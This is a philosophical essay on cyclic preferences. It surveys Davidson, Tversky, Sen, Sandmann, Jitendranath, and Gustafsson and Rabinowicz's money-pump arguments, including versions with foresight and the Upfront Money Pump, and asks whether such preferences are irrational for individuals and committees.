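# Cyclic preferences: exploitation, arbitrary choice and the rationality of group agents

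## What are cyclic preferences, and how can a person or a group come to have them?

Cyclic preferences are strict preferences that run in a circle, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Decision theorists, who study how rational agents choose, usually treat this pattern as a mistake, and most economic models exclude it. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake and, if so, why. The question also applies to groups, because a committee can end up with cyclic preferences by voting even when none of its members has them.

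The standard example comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. A department head offers a certain Mr. S. his choice of three posts:

- A: full professor, at $5,000 a year
- B: associate professor, at $5,500
- C: assistant professor, at $6,000

Mr. S. compares the posts two at a time. He prefers A to B because the extra prestige matters more to him than $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in salary is then $1,000, which is enough to outweigh the prestige. Although each judgement sounds sensible on its own, together they leave him with no favourite, since for every post there is another he likes better.

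If Mr. S. changed his mind between the first question and the last, his preferences are not cyclic. Davidson and colleagues treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period of time, and a particular choice as evidence of that disposition, so he has cyclic preferences only if he holds all three at the same time.

### Strict preference, indifference and the requirements on them

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the orthodox requirements of rationality, Gustafsson (2022) bases his definitions of preference on a single relation, "at least as good as", as judged by the person choosing. Someone *strictly prefers* X to Y if she finds X at least as good as Y but does not find Y at least as good as X. She is *indifferent* between them if she finds each at least as good as the other.

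Her preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, she finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. Completeness is easy to doubt. Davidson and colleagues wonder whether it even makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them, and a small change in price usually shows which is the case. If she is indifferent between two holidays, adding a dollar to the cost of one should make her prefer the other, but if she cannot compare them, it probably won't.

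*Transitivity* requires that if someone finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, they also find X at least as good as Z. *Acyclicity* requires only that strict preferences never form a circle of any length.

Every preference cycle violates transitivity. Mr. S. finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, so transitivity requires him to find A at least as good as C, but he strictly prefers C to A. Transitivity can also fail without a cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. Her strict preferences don't form a cycle, because she doesn't strictly prefer C to A. Going from A through B to C reveals no violation, since she finds A at least as good as C. The violation appears when we start from C. She finds C at least as good as A, and A at least as good as B, so transitivity requires her to find C at least as good as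 B, but she strictly prefers B to C.

An argument against cycles may show that Mr. S. is irrational without showing that the person with the tie is. Gustafsson thinks she is irrational too, but needs further premises to show it.

There is also a mathematical reason for wanting transitivity. Economists like to represent preferences by a *utility* scale, which always gives the preferred option the higher number. Tversky (1969) pointed out in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that such a scale exists only if preferences are transitive, and that transitivity is enough when the set of options is finite and the person can compare every pair. A cycle would require A's number to exceed B's, B's to exceed C's, and C's to exceed A's, which is impossible.

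### Differences too small to notice

A person can come to have cyclic preferences because her senses cannot detect small differences. In Gustafsson's example, cups of coffee A, B and C contain one, two and three lumps of sugar. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when two cups taste the same she prefers the one with less sugar, for her health. So she prefers A to B and B to C. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers C to A.

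Theories of utility had generally assumed that indifference is transitive. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, worked out what happens when it isn't, because people cannot perfectly tell options apart. Luce imagined 401 cups of coffee, running from one cube of sugar to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. A drinker who prefers one cube to five will still be indifferent between any cup and its neighbour. Her indifference is therefore not transitive, but her preferences don't form a cycle, since all the small steps are ties. A cycle appears if the drinker breaks those ties against her overall taste, as when someone who likes her coffee sweet mildly prefers less sugar whenever she can't taste the difference.

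Money can also give a person cyclic preferences. Edward's *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples* retells a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a patient wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1000. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, and each step up earns him £10,000. He therefore prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1000. Yet he would rather be at 0 with nothing than at 1000 with all the money, so his preferences form a cycle of 1,001 settings.

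The coffee drinker's preferences can remain cyclic even if she admits that A and B differ, because she can still choose by what she tastes in the two cups in front of her. Two arguments that such small differences are real, even if nobody can feel them, seem right. Davidson and colleagues, writing about indifference, point out that anyone who holds the first item in such a series to be better than the last must, to be rational, hold that *some* neighbouring pair differs in value. Otherwise a string of even swaps would take them from the best to the worst. Gustafsson adds that the coffee drinker can detect the difference between one lump and two indirectly, because she can taste the difference between one lump and three but not between two and three.

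### Options that differ in several ways

Mr. S.'s preferences form a cycle because he weighs both rank and salary but disregards small differences in salary, even though he can easily notice a difference of $500. He chooses as if he followed a rule of taking the higher salary when the salaries differ by more than $500 and the higher rank otherwise.

Tversky stated this kind of rule in general form and illustrated it with an employer who compares job applicants on intelligence and experience. The employer cares far more about intelligence but knows that the test scores are unreliable. As a sensible precaution, the employer goes by experience whenever two applicants' intelligence scores differ by one unit or less. Suppose applicant A scores 2 on intelligence and 6 on experience, B scores 3 and 4, and C scores 4 and 2. A and B are too close on intelligence, so A wins on experience, and B beats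 C in the same way. But C and A are two units apart on intelligence, so C beats A. The employer therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle.

Tversky tested whether real people choose like this, using five gambles. From the first gamble to the last, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card showed the chance as a slice of a disc rather than as a number, so that neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. Out of 18 Harvard undergraduates, Tversky picked the eight whose first answers suggested the pattern, then had them choose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. Six of the eight mostly took the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart, and for five of them the departure from transitivity was statistically significant. In an interview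 afterwards, one student described this way of choosing quite accurately, but when asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Since Tversky selected the eight participants in advance, the experiment cannot show how common such people are, and it may not even show that they exist. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reanalyze the data and argue that nobody yet has unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individuals. People often answer the same question differently on different days, so it is hard to tell a stable cycle from a ranking that changes from day to day.

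Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, disagree, and they tested people with lotteries designed to produce cycles. Their design relies on a surprising fact about probability, which three decks of cards can illustrate. Deck A has cards numbered 2, 4 and 9, deck B has 1, 6 and 8, and deck C has 3, 5 and 7. If one card is drawn from each of two decks and the higher card wins, A beats B in five cases out of nine, and B beats C and C beats A equally often. Anyone who always prefers the deck more likely to win therefore has cyclic preferences, even if they perceive every difference and ignore none. Butler and Pogrebna report cycles in their subjects' choices that they do not think wavering can explain. The psychology remains unsettled, but whether a cycle would be irrational does not depend on how many people have one.

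A last individual case leads straight to groups. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in an example that Edward also retells, is choosing between three flats and cares about size, view and commute. Call the largest flat A and the smallest C:

| Flat | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 m² | a brick wall | 30 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 40 m² | a garden | 5 minutes |

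Thoma prefers flat A to flat B because it is larger and closer to work. She prefers B to C because it is larger and has a better view, and C to A because it has a better view and a much shorter commute. Each time, she prefers the flat that is better on two of the three criteria. From best to worst, the flats rank A, B, C by size; B, C, A by view; and C, A, B by commute.

### The committee of three

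The same three rankings could belong to three members of a committee. Member 1 ranks the options B, C, A, member 2 ranks them C, A, B, and member 3 ranks them A, B, C. The committee compares the options two at a time and decides by majority vote.

| Vote | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | B | A | A | A wins, 2 to 1 |
| B or C? | B | C | B | B wins, 2 to 1 |
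| C or A? | C | C | A | C wins, 2 to 1 |

A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. This is a *majority cycle*, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. It has the same structure as Mr. S's preferences but a different origin. Each committee member has a clear first, second and third choice, and none of them ignores a small difference or fails to taste one. The cycle appears because a different pair of members makes up the majority each time: 2 and 3 in the first vote, 1 and 3 in the second, and 1 and 2 in the third. The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that the problem is not limited to majority voting.

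The same arithmetic helps to explain why experiments on individuals are hard to interpret. Suppose one person's ranking changes from day to day among the three in the table, and she holds each equally often. Over many trials she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices will look cyclic even though her preferences were not cyclic on any single day.

So far, "the committee prefers A to B" has meant only that most of its members do. Whether a group can have preferences of its own, in the sense that Mr. S. does, is a further question. Davidson and colleagues spoke of the preferences of firms, families and countries as well as those of individuals. A person can also acquire cyclic preferences from a group. Gustafsson describes a dedicated democrat who prefers one option to another whenever most people do, so if the majority's preferences are cyclic,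 hers are too.

The charge of exploitation is that a trader can offer someone with cyclic preferences a series of swaps that leaves them paying for something they could have kept for free. The department head's offers to move Mr. S. from post to post for $25 a move are an example. The charge of arbitrary choice is that whichever of A, B and C someone with these preferences takes, they prefer one of the others, so their preferences either support no choice or can be cited in support of any.

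## Does a preference cycle leave no option justified, or every option?

Suppose the department head stops trading and asks Mr. S. which post he wants. Mr. S. chooses once and pays nothing, so nobody can exploit him. Davidson and colleagues still think his preferences are irrational, because preferences are meant to guide choice. The obvious rule is to take an option only if you prefer nothing else on offer to it. Mr. S. can't follow that rule, because for each post there is another he prefers. Davidson and colleagues grant that each preference may rest on a good reason, but they think no reasons could justify holding all three together.

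Gustafsson suggests that they meant even the department head's paid offers to make this point. On that reading, the offers show that Mr. S. would regret whichever of the three posts he chose, not that he would lose money. The economist Gordon Tullock made this kind of argument from regret in 1964.

### When is there a best option?

A *menu* is the set of options available on some occasion. An option is *best* on a menu if the person finds it at least as good as everything else there. It is *maximal* if she prefers nothing else there to it. The two standards give different results only when she cannot compare some of the options. For example, if she can't compare an apple with an orange, neither is best but both are maximal. For Mr. S, no option on a menu of A, B and C is best or maximal.

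The economist Amartya Sen proved that if there are finitely many options and a person can compare every pair of them, then every menu has a best option exactly when her preferences are acyclic. Jitendranath (2024) takes this result as a starting point in *Optimization and Beyond*.

To prove this, first suppose she has a cycle and faces a menu containing only its members. For each option she prefers another, so none is best. Now suppose she has no cycle, and start with any option on any menu. If it isn't best, then it is not at least as good as some other option on the menu, and since she can compare the two, she must strictly prefer the other. She moves to that option and repeats the step. She can never return to an option she has left, because that would complete a cycle. The menu is finite, so she must eventually stop, and she can only stop at a best option.

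The result concerns *every* menu, but someone with cyclic preferences may still have a best option on many of them. If the department head also offered a deanship that Mr. S. preferred to all three posts, he could take it and ignore the cycle. The argument therefore applies only when the cycle is at the top of the menu.

It also does not apply to someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. She finds A at least as good as both B and C, so she can justify choosing A.

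Some philosophers deny that a justified choice has to win a comparison. Michael Slote holds that an option can be justified because it is good enough, and Michael Stocker holds that its own merits can justify it, however it compares with the rest. On either view, Mr. S. could defend taking B by saying that an associate professorship at $5,500 is a good job. This defence seems reasonable, but A and C are good jobs too, so it doesn't help him choose among the three. His preferences also no longer play any part in the choice, so the defence is not enough to support cyclic preferences as a guide to action.

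### How the order of comparison settles the choice

Mr. S. might instead say that he can justify any of the three posts. He can take A because he prefers it to B, B because he prefers it to C, or C because he prefers it to A. As stated, this reasoning is too weak to take seriously, because someone who ranked the posts A, B, C could use it to justify B on the grounds that B is better than C, while ignoring A.

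In a better version, he ignores nothing. He compares two posts, keeps the one he prefers, and compares it with the third.

| First comparison | He keeps | Then he compares it with | He ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | C | C |
| B and C | B | A | A |
| C and A | C | B | B |

In every row he considers all three posts and follows his preference at each step, yet he ends with a different post each time. Whichever post he leaves until last wins. If he ranked them A, B, C, he would end with A in all three rows, and the order wouldn't matter. (When a committee votes in this way, whoever sets the order gains power over the result.)

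The complaint that such choices are arbitrary goes back to *Truth and Probability*, an essay written in 1926 by the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. Ramsey counted transitivity among the laws of preference. He wrote that someone who broke those laws would choose differently depending on the precise form in which the options were offered, which he thought absurd. In the next sentence he added the charge of exploitation, that a cunning bettor could make such a person lose whatever happened.

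The complaints that no option is justified and that any option is justified are compatible, because they rely on different tests. If Mr. S. can justify an option only when he prefers nothing else on the menu to it, he can't justify any of them, and his preferences don't help him choose. If an option only has to win the last of a series of pairwise comparisons, he can justify whichever one he likes, provided he picks the order. The result then depends on which two posts he happened to compare first, which he doesn't care about.

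### A cycle as indecision

Sandmann (2023), in *Irrationality and Indecision*, thinks the first of these descriptions captures something arguments about exploitation miss. In Sandmann's example, a student choosing a major prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She will choose only once, so she cannot be exploited through a series of trades. She could leave out philosophy, compare the other two, and choose political science, but she would then be ignoring information she considers relevant. If she wants to justify her choice to herself in light of all three subjects, she reaches an impasse.

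She may find a way out. She might discover a fourth subject, such as mathematics, that she prefers to all of them. She might learn that philosophy majors can take courses on quantum theory, which drew her to physics, and so come to prefer philosophy to physics. Or she might get tired of the question and settle for a lower standard of justification. In these cases Sandmann calls her *provisionally* undecided. If she has tried everything and the impasse remains, she is *solidly* undecided.

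Being undecided because of a cycle differs from being undecided because two options seem equally good, or because one can't compare them. The two standards of choice defined above bring out the difference:

| How she compares the options | Which are best? | Which are maximal? |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences form a cycle | None | None |
| She is indifferent between them | All | All |
| She cannot compare them | None | All |

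A cycle also needs at least three options, whereas a person can be indifferent between two, or unable to compare them. Sandmann's view differs slightly from the table's last row. Sandmann thinks that someone who cannot compare the options can't begin to work out what either standard requires of her. She may choose any of them, but she has to justify her choice in some other way.

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish *choosing*, which people do for a reason, from *picking*, which they do without one, as when a shopper takes one of several identical tins. Picking makes sense when the options look alike and taking nothing would be worse. Sandmann accepts that the student could get a major by picking one, or by giving each subject a one-in-three chance. But for a decision this important, she may find that neither method justifies the major she ends up with.

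Sandmann does not offer this account as a defence of cyclic preferences. A person who keeps acting on a cycle can still end up worse off by her own standards, and that may be irrational. Sandmann adds that a cycle can matter even to someone who never acts on it. Sandmann also rejects the idea that people with cycles have no real preferences, since the student does prefer physics to philosophy when she compares the two.

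I easily recognise the student's predicament, but how much it counts against her preferences depends on the standard she sets herself. If she is happy to lower that standard, Sandmann has no further objection.

A cycle also need not keep Mr. S. deliberating for ever, even though he thinks of a post he prefers whenever he is about to settle on one. Vartiainen (2006), in *Cognitive Equilibrium*, shows how he can stop if he can predict his own reasoning. Vartiainen models deliberation as a game that a person plays alone. One option is on the table, and at each step the person either takes it or replaces it with another. Suppose A is on the table. Mr. S. prefers C, but he expects that if he moved to C he would then move on to B and stop there. He prefers A to B, so he takes A.

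For this to work, his plan has to depend on how he reached an option as well as which option it is. Vartiainen proves that a plan which ignores this history works only when the person prefers one option to all the rest. The option he starts from can also affect where he ends up, so some of the arbitrariness that bothered Ramsey remains. And although Mr. S. has now settled on A, his only reason for not taking C is that he doesn't expect to stop there, which explains his choice better than it justifies it.

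### Picking as if the options were tied

Jitendranath defends a simpler rule. When a person's top options form a cycle, she may treat them as if they were equally good and pick any of them. Formally, the rule counts X as at least as good as Y whenever a chain of "at least as good as" judgements leads from X to Y. In a cycle, such a chain leads from every member to every other, so they all tie. Jitendranath calls a choice *hard* if the person has no rationally justified option, and argues that being unable to compare the options makes a choice hard but a cycle does not.

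Jitendranath supports this with two tests borrowed from Sen. One is to look for cases in which a rule gives an answer that nobody could accept. Sen's own rule for people who cannot compare their options is to take any maximal one, and Jitendranath thinks it fails this test in Sophie's Choice. A guard in a Nazi camp tells a mother that one of her two children will live and that she must decide which. She cannot rank the two outcomes, so both are maximal, and by Sen's rule she has a justified choice, which Jitendranath finds unacceptable.

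Jitendranath finds no case involving cycles that is as damaging. The philosopher Larry Temkin describes a series of lives that starts with two years of excruciating torture. Each later life contains slightly milder pain for twice as long, and the last contains millions of years of something like a hangnail. Temkin thinks each life is better than the next, yet the last is better than the first. But philosophers dispute whether this is a real cycle, partly because people's intuitions about millions of years may be unreliable. The undisputed cycles come from sensible-looking rules, such as majority voting or the one Tversky's employer used, and picking does not seem outrageous in those cases.

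The mother's case also shows a gap in Davidson and colleagues' argument that Mr. S. is irrational. She has no choice she can justify, but nobody would call her irrational. The argument therefore needs the further premise that Mr. S.'s difficulty comes from his own preferences and not from a terrible situation. That is plausible, since he is choosing among three ordinary job offers.

The other test is whether a rule fits with more basic principles. Jitendranath proposes the principle that if you would choose X from a menu, and would choose Y when offered only X and Y, then you may choose Y when it is added to the menu. For example, if you would choose economics from among the social sciences, and philosophy over economics, you may choose philosophy when it is offered alongside all the social sciences.

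Applied to Mr. S., the principle works as follows. From B and C he takes B. Between B and A he takes A. So he may take A from all three. Starting from the other two pairs, he may take B or C as well. (For larger menus Jitendranath adds a principle of Sen's, that an option you may take from each of two menus is one you may take when they are combined.)

These are the steps in the table of comparisons above. Ramsey thought it absurd that each order of comparison should lead to a different choice, and Jitendranath's principle makes all of those choices permissible. Anyone who thinks a cycle leaves no option justified will reject the principle, because it applies even if the person prefers another option on the menu to the new one. If she prefers sociology to philosophy, it is not obvious that preferring philosophy to economics is enough to make choosing philosophy permissible.

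Jitendranath's case against Sen uses a similar principle. If choosing from a menu isn't hard, and choosing between a new option and anything you would take from that menu isn't hard, then choosing from the menu with the new option added isn't hard either. Sen's rule always permits something from a menu of one or two options, so by adding options one at a time we could show that no choice is ever hard. But this principle, too, assumes what is in dispute about cycles. Mr. S. has no trouble choosing between A and B, or between A and C, and the question is whether his trouble starts when he faces all three.

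The first of two objections Jitendranath considers comes from Sen's version of the story of Buridan's ass, which starves because it cannot decide between two haystacks. Sen's donkey cannot rank the haystacks, but either is better than starving, so it should take one. Jitendranath replies that if the cost of waiting gives the donkey a reason to take either, it now has grounds for ranking them as equal. If it has not yet discovered such costs, it should find out more before treating the haystacks as tied. Jitendranath extends this advice to options in a cycle, which is hard to reconcile with permission to pick from them.

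The second objection is that traders can exploit people with cyclic preferences. Jitendranath answers that preferences can be well grounded in sensible principles even if holding them is costly, and that the objection would also rule out preferences that allow a justified choice. Suppose someone prefers X to Y but is indifferent between Y and Z and between X and Z. X and Z are both best, so she can justifiably choose either. Yet a trader could charge her $4 to swap Y for X, then pay her $1 to swap X for Z and another $1 to swap Z for Y, leaving her with Y again and $2 poorer. Jitendranath thinks it is obvious that choosing the best option is rational, and concludes that being open to exploitation cannot show irrationality. But a person can choose well according to preferences that are faulty. Gustafsson, who thinks preferences with this pattern of ties are irrational too, would accept the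 example and conclude that being open to exploitation does show irrationality.

### Adding a slightly worse option

A fourth option makes the picking rule harder to defend. Let A-minus be the same full professorship as A, at the same salary but with a slightly worse office. Mr. S. prefers A to A-minus, since the office is the only difference. He still prefers A-minus to B for the prestige, and C to A-minus for the money. His other preferences are unchanged.

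The picking rule permits every option in the *top cycle*, the smallest set whose members he prefers to everything outside it. A, B and C no longer form such a set, because he does not prefer B to A-minus. The top cycle must therefore include A-minus, and the four options form a larger cycle in which he prefers A to A-minus, A-minus to B, B to C, and C to A. The picking rule thus permits him to take the professorship with the worse office even when he is also offered the same post with the better office.

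Gustafsson notes that a rule proposed by the philosopher Thomas Schwartz in 1970 has this consequence. Jitendranath's first test is meant to detect just this kind of unacceptable answer. The consequence also counts against the principle behind the second test. Under that principle, Mr. S. may choose B from A, B and C. Since he prefers A-minus to B, he may then choose A-minus when it is added to those options. It seems better to give up the principle than to accept that result.

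Another rule avoids it by keeping only the *uncovered set*, the options that no other option covers. One option *covers* another if the person prefers it to that option and to everything that option beats. A-minus beats only B. Mr. S. prefers A to both A-minus and B, so A covers A-minus and the rule removes it. Nothing covers the other three. For example, C beats A but does not cover it, because A beats B and C does not.

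| Rule | What Mr. S. may take from A, A-minus, B and C |
|---|---|
| Take an option only if you prefer nothing else to it | Nothing |
| Take anything in the top cycle | A, A-minus, B or C |
| Take anything in the uncovered set | A, B or C |

The uncovered set has a rationale besides giving the right answer in this case. If someone asks Mr. S. why he took A when he prefers C, he can answer that he prefers B to C, and A to B. He can defend B and C in the same way, but not A-minus. To defend taking A-minus over A, he would need an option that he prefers to A but likes less than A-minus, and there isn't one. Vartiainen's model gives the same result, because a person in it can settle on an option only if they have such a defense against every other option.

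So a cycle does not make every choice justifiable. Someone who doesn't require a justified choice to beat or tie with every other option can still have good grounds for ruling some options out. How many are ruled out depends on the rule used. The uncovered set leaves Mr. S. with three posts and no reason to prefer any one of them overall, so he has to pick one arbitrarily.

The rule also protects Mr. S. only while A is available. Gustafsson points out that without A, nothing covers A-minus. A-minus, B and C then form an ordinary cycle of three, and the rule permits all of them. A trader who can make A unavailable before the last offer may therefore still get Mr. S. to accept A-minus.

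## How does a money pump work, and does foresight stop it?

The charge of exploitation rests on a series of swaps that philosophers call a *money pump*. The department head can run one on Mr. S., who already holds contract A, the full professorship, by making him three offers. The first is to swap A for C, and Mr. S. accepts because he prefers C to A. The second is to swap C for B, and he accepts because he prefers B to C. The third is to swap B for A-minus, which is now the full professorship less a $25 fee. He prefers A-minus to B, so he pays. He ends up in the post he started with and has $25 less, which he could have avoided by refusing the first offer.

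In the original story Mr. S. pays for every move, but one payment is enough. Gustafsson adds that the payment doesn't have to be in money. Giving away money you don't care about isn't irrational, so Mr. S. has to lose something he does care about, such as a better office.

The last offer works only if Mr. S. would give up something to have A rather than B. Gustafsson assumes that anyone with a strict preference would give up at least a tiny amount. Without this assumption, Mr. S. could escape by never paying for a swap. The assumption looks doubtful for someone whose preference is so slight that a single cent would outweigh it. The department head could then ask him to accept a small chance of losing a cent instead. She would gain money only some of the time, but she would never risk losing any.

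A more careful Mr. S. might plan ahead with the uncovered-set rule and aim for B. But once he has accepted the first two offers, he can no longer get A, so the rule no longer excludes A-minus. Planning doesn't protect him unless he also considers what he will do later.

### Seeing the offers coming

Most people's first reply is that Mr. S. will foresee where the trades lead and stop trading. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) quotes the philosopher Frederic Schick, who gave this reply in 1986 on the grounds that Mr. S. "need not act as if he wore blinders".

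The department head can't solve this problem by keeping the later offers secret. People often lose money to others who know more, and that doesn't make them irrational. To show that the preferences are at fault, the pump has to work on someone who knows every offer in advance. So from here on, Mr. S. knows the whole sequence before he answers the first offer, and his preferences stay the same.

He can then use *backward induction*, which means predicting his last choice first and working back to the present one.

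| Offer | If he accepts, he ends with | If he refuses, he ends with | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: A-minus for B | A-minus | B | Accept |
| Second: B for C | A-minus | C | Refuse |
| First: C for A | C | A | Accept |

As before, Mr. S. prefers C to A-minus. He accepts the first offer, refuses the second and keeps C. He has paid nothing, and he likes his new post better than his old one.

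Rabinowicz shows that adding more options or more rounds would not help the department head. As long as a refusal ends the offers, Mr. S. can correctly predict the final result of accepting the first one, and he will accept only if he prefers that result to what he has.

### Offers that come back

Rabinowicz had argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump. Two years later he found a version that it doesn't stop. The only change is that refusing an offer no longer ends the matter. There are three rounds, and in each one the department head offers Mr. S. the next step round the circle from whatever he holds: C for A, B for C, or A-minus for B. If he refuses, he gets the same offer in the next round. Working backwards again gives this table:

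| Round | He holds | If he accepts, he ends with | If he refuses, he ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | A-minus | B |
| 3 | C | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | A |
| 2 | C | A-minus | B |
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | A-minus | B |

In every row Mr. S. prefers what he gets by accepting. He therefore accepts all three offers and ends with A-minus, even though he could have kept A by refusing three times. Refusing once would only leave him one step further back in the cycle when the offers run out, and he always prefers to be one step further on. The same reasoning works for longer cycles and more rounds, as long as the fees never grow large enough to reverse his preferences.

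But this relies on a strong form of backward induction. According to the table, refusing the first offer is a mistake, yet the table also assumes that if Mr. S. did refuse, he would choose perfectly from then on and trust himself to do so. Critics of backward induction, such as the economist Ken Binmore, question this assumption, since someone who has just acted irrationally has some evidence that he will do it again.

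Gustafsson shows that such doubts can stop the pump. Suppose Mr. S. expects that if he accepted the first offer, he would then refuse the other two and keep C. If he refuses the first offer, he expects to accept the other two and end with B. He prefers B to C, so he refuses, and nobody exploits him. His expectations are also consistent, because he expects to behave oddly only after a mistake, and accepting the first offer would now be one.

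Rabinowicz suggests that in a short sequence, someone firmly committed to backward induction could dismiss an earlier lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), replies that this doesn't apply to people who are less confident in themselves. Even a fairly confident person who had refused twice might find two isolated mistakes too much of a coincidence.

### Paying at the start

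Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by reversing the order of the offers. In their Upfront Money Pump, Mr. S. again starts with A. The department head first offers him A-minus for A, which means paying $25 for nothing. If he refuses, the head offers him B for A, and if he refuses that, C for A. The offers stop once he accepts one, and he keeps A if he refuses all three.

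| Offer | If he accepts, he ends with | If he refuses, he ends with | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | Accept |
| Second: B for A | B | C | Accept |
| First: A-minus for A | A-minus | B | Accept |

So Mr. S. pays $25 straight away to keep the post he already had, because he knows that if he refuses he will end up with B. He would rather pay than have B.

The pump works on cycles of any length, but the reason is easier to see in a long one. Warren Quinn's patient prefers each setting of his device, with the money that comes with it, to the setting below, but prefers 0 to 1000. Suppose he is at 0 and a doctor offers to leave him alone for a small fee. If he refuses, the doctor will offer to move him to 1000, then to 999, and so on down to 1. The patient would accept the last offer, because he prefers 1 to 0. He would therefore accept 2 if the doctor got that far, because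 he prefers it to 1, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier offer, up to 1000. He foresees that he will end up at 1000 if he refuses to pay, so he pays to stay at 0. Yet he could have stayed there for free by refusing every offer.

For this pump, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume only that as long as Mr. S. hasn't chosen irrationally, he will go on choosing rationally and trusting himself to do so. They then prove that he can't rationally refuse the first offer. Unlike the argument for the pump with repeated offers, theirs doesn't depend on what he would do after a mistake.

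Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. Then Mr. S. can reach the second offer without having made a mistake. Suppose that refusing the second offer is rational too. Then he can also reach the third without a mistake, so he would take C there, and he knows this when he considers the second offer. But then refusing the second offer means getting C when he could have had B, which he prefers. So refusing the second offer is irrational, and he would take B. He can foresee this at the first offer, so refusing that offer means getting B when he could have had A-minus, which he prefers. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational, which contradicts the first supposition.

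Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that accepting, by contrast, makes perfect sense if he expects to end up with B otherwise, as he well might.

The same proof fails for the pump with repeated offers, because we would have to show that accepting the first offer leads to A-minus. If refusing that offer is rational, accepting it might be a mistake, and we can't be sure what Mr. S. would do next. This problem doesn't arise in the Upfront Money Pump, where he has nothing left to decide once he accepts.

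The department head can also make the loss as large as he likes by adding offers at the start. Suppose that, whatever the prices, Mr. S. prefers each post to the next in the cycle as long as it costs only a cent more. The last offer is now C for one cent. Before it come B for two cents, A for three cents, C for four, and so on, working backwards. He prefers each of these to what he would get by refusing it, so he accepts whichever comes first. If that is A for $1,000,000.02, he pays it. The full sequence contains over a hundred million offers, but the department head has to make only the first.

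A man choosing between salaries of $5,000 and $6,000 probably wouldn't have such steady preferences at a million dollars. This matters little to the argument, though, because Gustafsson thinks that paying *any* amount for something you could have kept for free is enough to show irrationality.

### What the argument assumes

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson builds the case against cyclic preferences on the Upfront Money Pump and six premises. In plain terms, they are:

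- A strict preference is always worth some small payment.
- A person uses backward induction, at least as long as he has not yet chosen irrationally.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- What it is rational to choose now depends only on what you can still get.
- Someone with the cycle could face these offers in this order.
- If a set of preferences would force someone to be irrational in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

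The assumptions about small payments and about the possibility of the offers seem fairly safe, at least for Mr. S. The argument depends much more on the last premise. Hardly anyone will ever meet a trader like the department head, so a person with cyclic preferences might reasonably not worry about them. Gustafsson answers that rationality shouldn't be a matter of luck, so it can't depend on the situation you happen to end up in.

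The argument also depends heavily on the premise that it is irrational to pay for what you could have kept. Rabinowicz, who found the first pump that works on people with foresight, doubts that being exploited proves irrationality. In his example, you have good grounds to expect that someone will brainwash you into being far too sceptical about some claim, so it would be foolish to treat your future opinion as a guide to the truth. But the philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who distrusts their own future opinions, using a series of bets that each look good at the time but together guarantee a loss. Your distrust is therefore reasonable even though it lets a bookmaker exploit you. Rabinowicz concludes, much as Jitendranath does, that if someone could have good grounds for cyclic preferences, the pump alone might not show that they are irrational.

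The comparison is imperfect because the bookmaker profits from a change in your beliefs between bets, whereas Mr. S.'s preferences stay the same. Gustafsson makes a similar point against the philosopher Brian Hedden, who compares the victims of money pumps to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Those players each choose rationally and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, but they want different things. Mr. S. wants the same things at every offer and remembers what he has done, so if he still can't coordinate with himself, it is natural to blame his preferences.

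People also dispute the premise that only what you can still get matters. Under this premise, Mr. S. can't justify refusing C at the last offer by saying he had decided to keep A. Supporters of *resolute choice*, which means sticking to a plan even when a later preference favours leaving it, reject the premise. Other defenders of cyclic preferences would have him regulate his earlier choices or describe the outcomes in finer detail.

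Johanna Thoma raises a different objection, to arguments that combine backward induction with the rule that you should follow a plan whose result you would have chosen at the start. Backward induction makes sense if you are trying, at each moment, to get what you then prefer from the remaining options, while the rule makes sense if you are trying to do well by your preferences over everything that was open to you at the beginning. Thoma thinks these aims can conflict.

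Gustafsson's premise about paying is weaker than Thoma's rule, but he sees no harm in accepting both aims. He says that the aims never conflict for someone with orthodox preferences, and that if Mr. S.'s preferences force him to fail at one of them, this is what the argument was meant to show. This should persuade anyone who finds both aims compelling, but someone who wants to defend cyclic preferences can still give one of them up.

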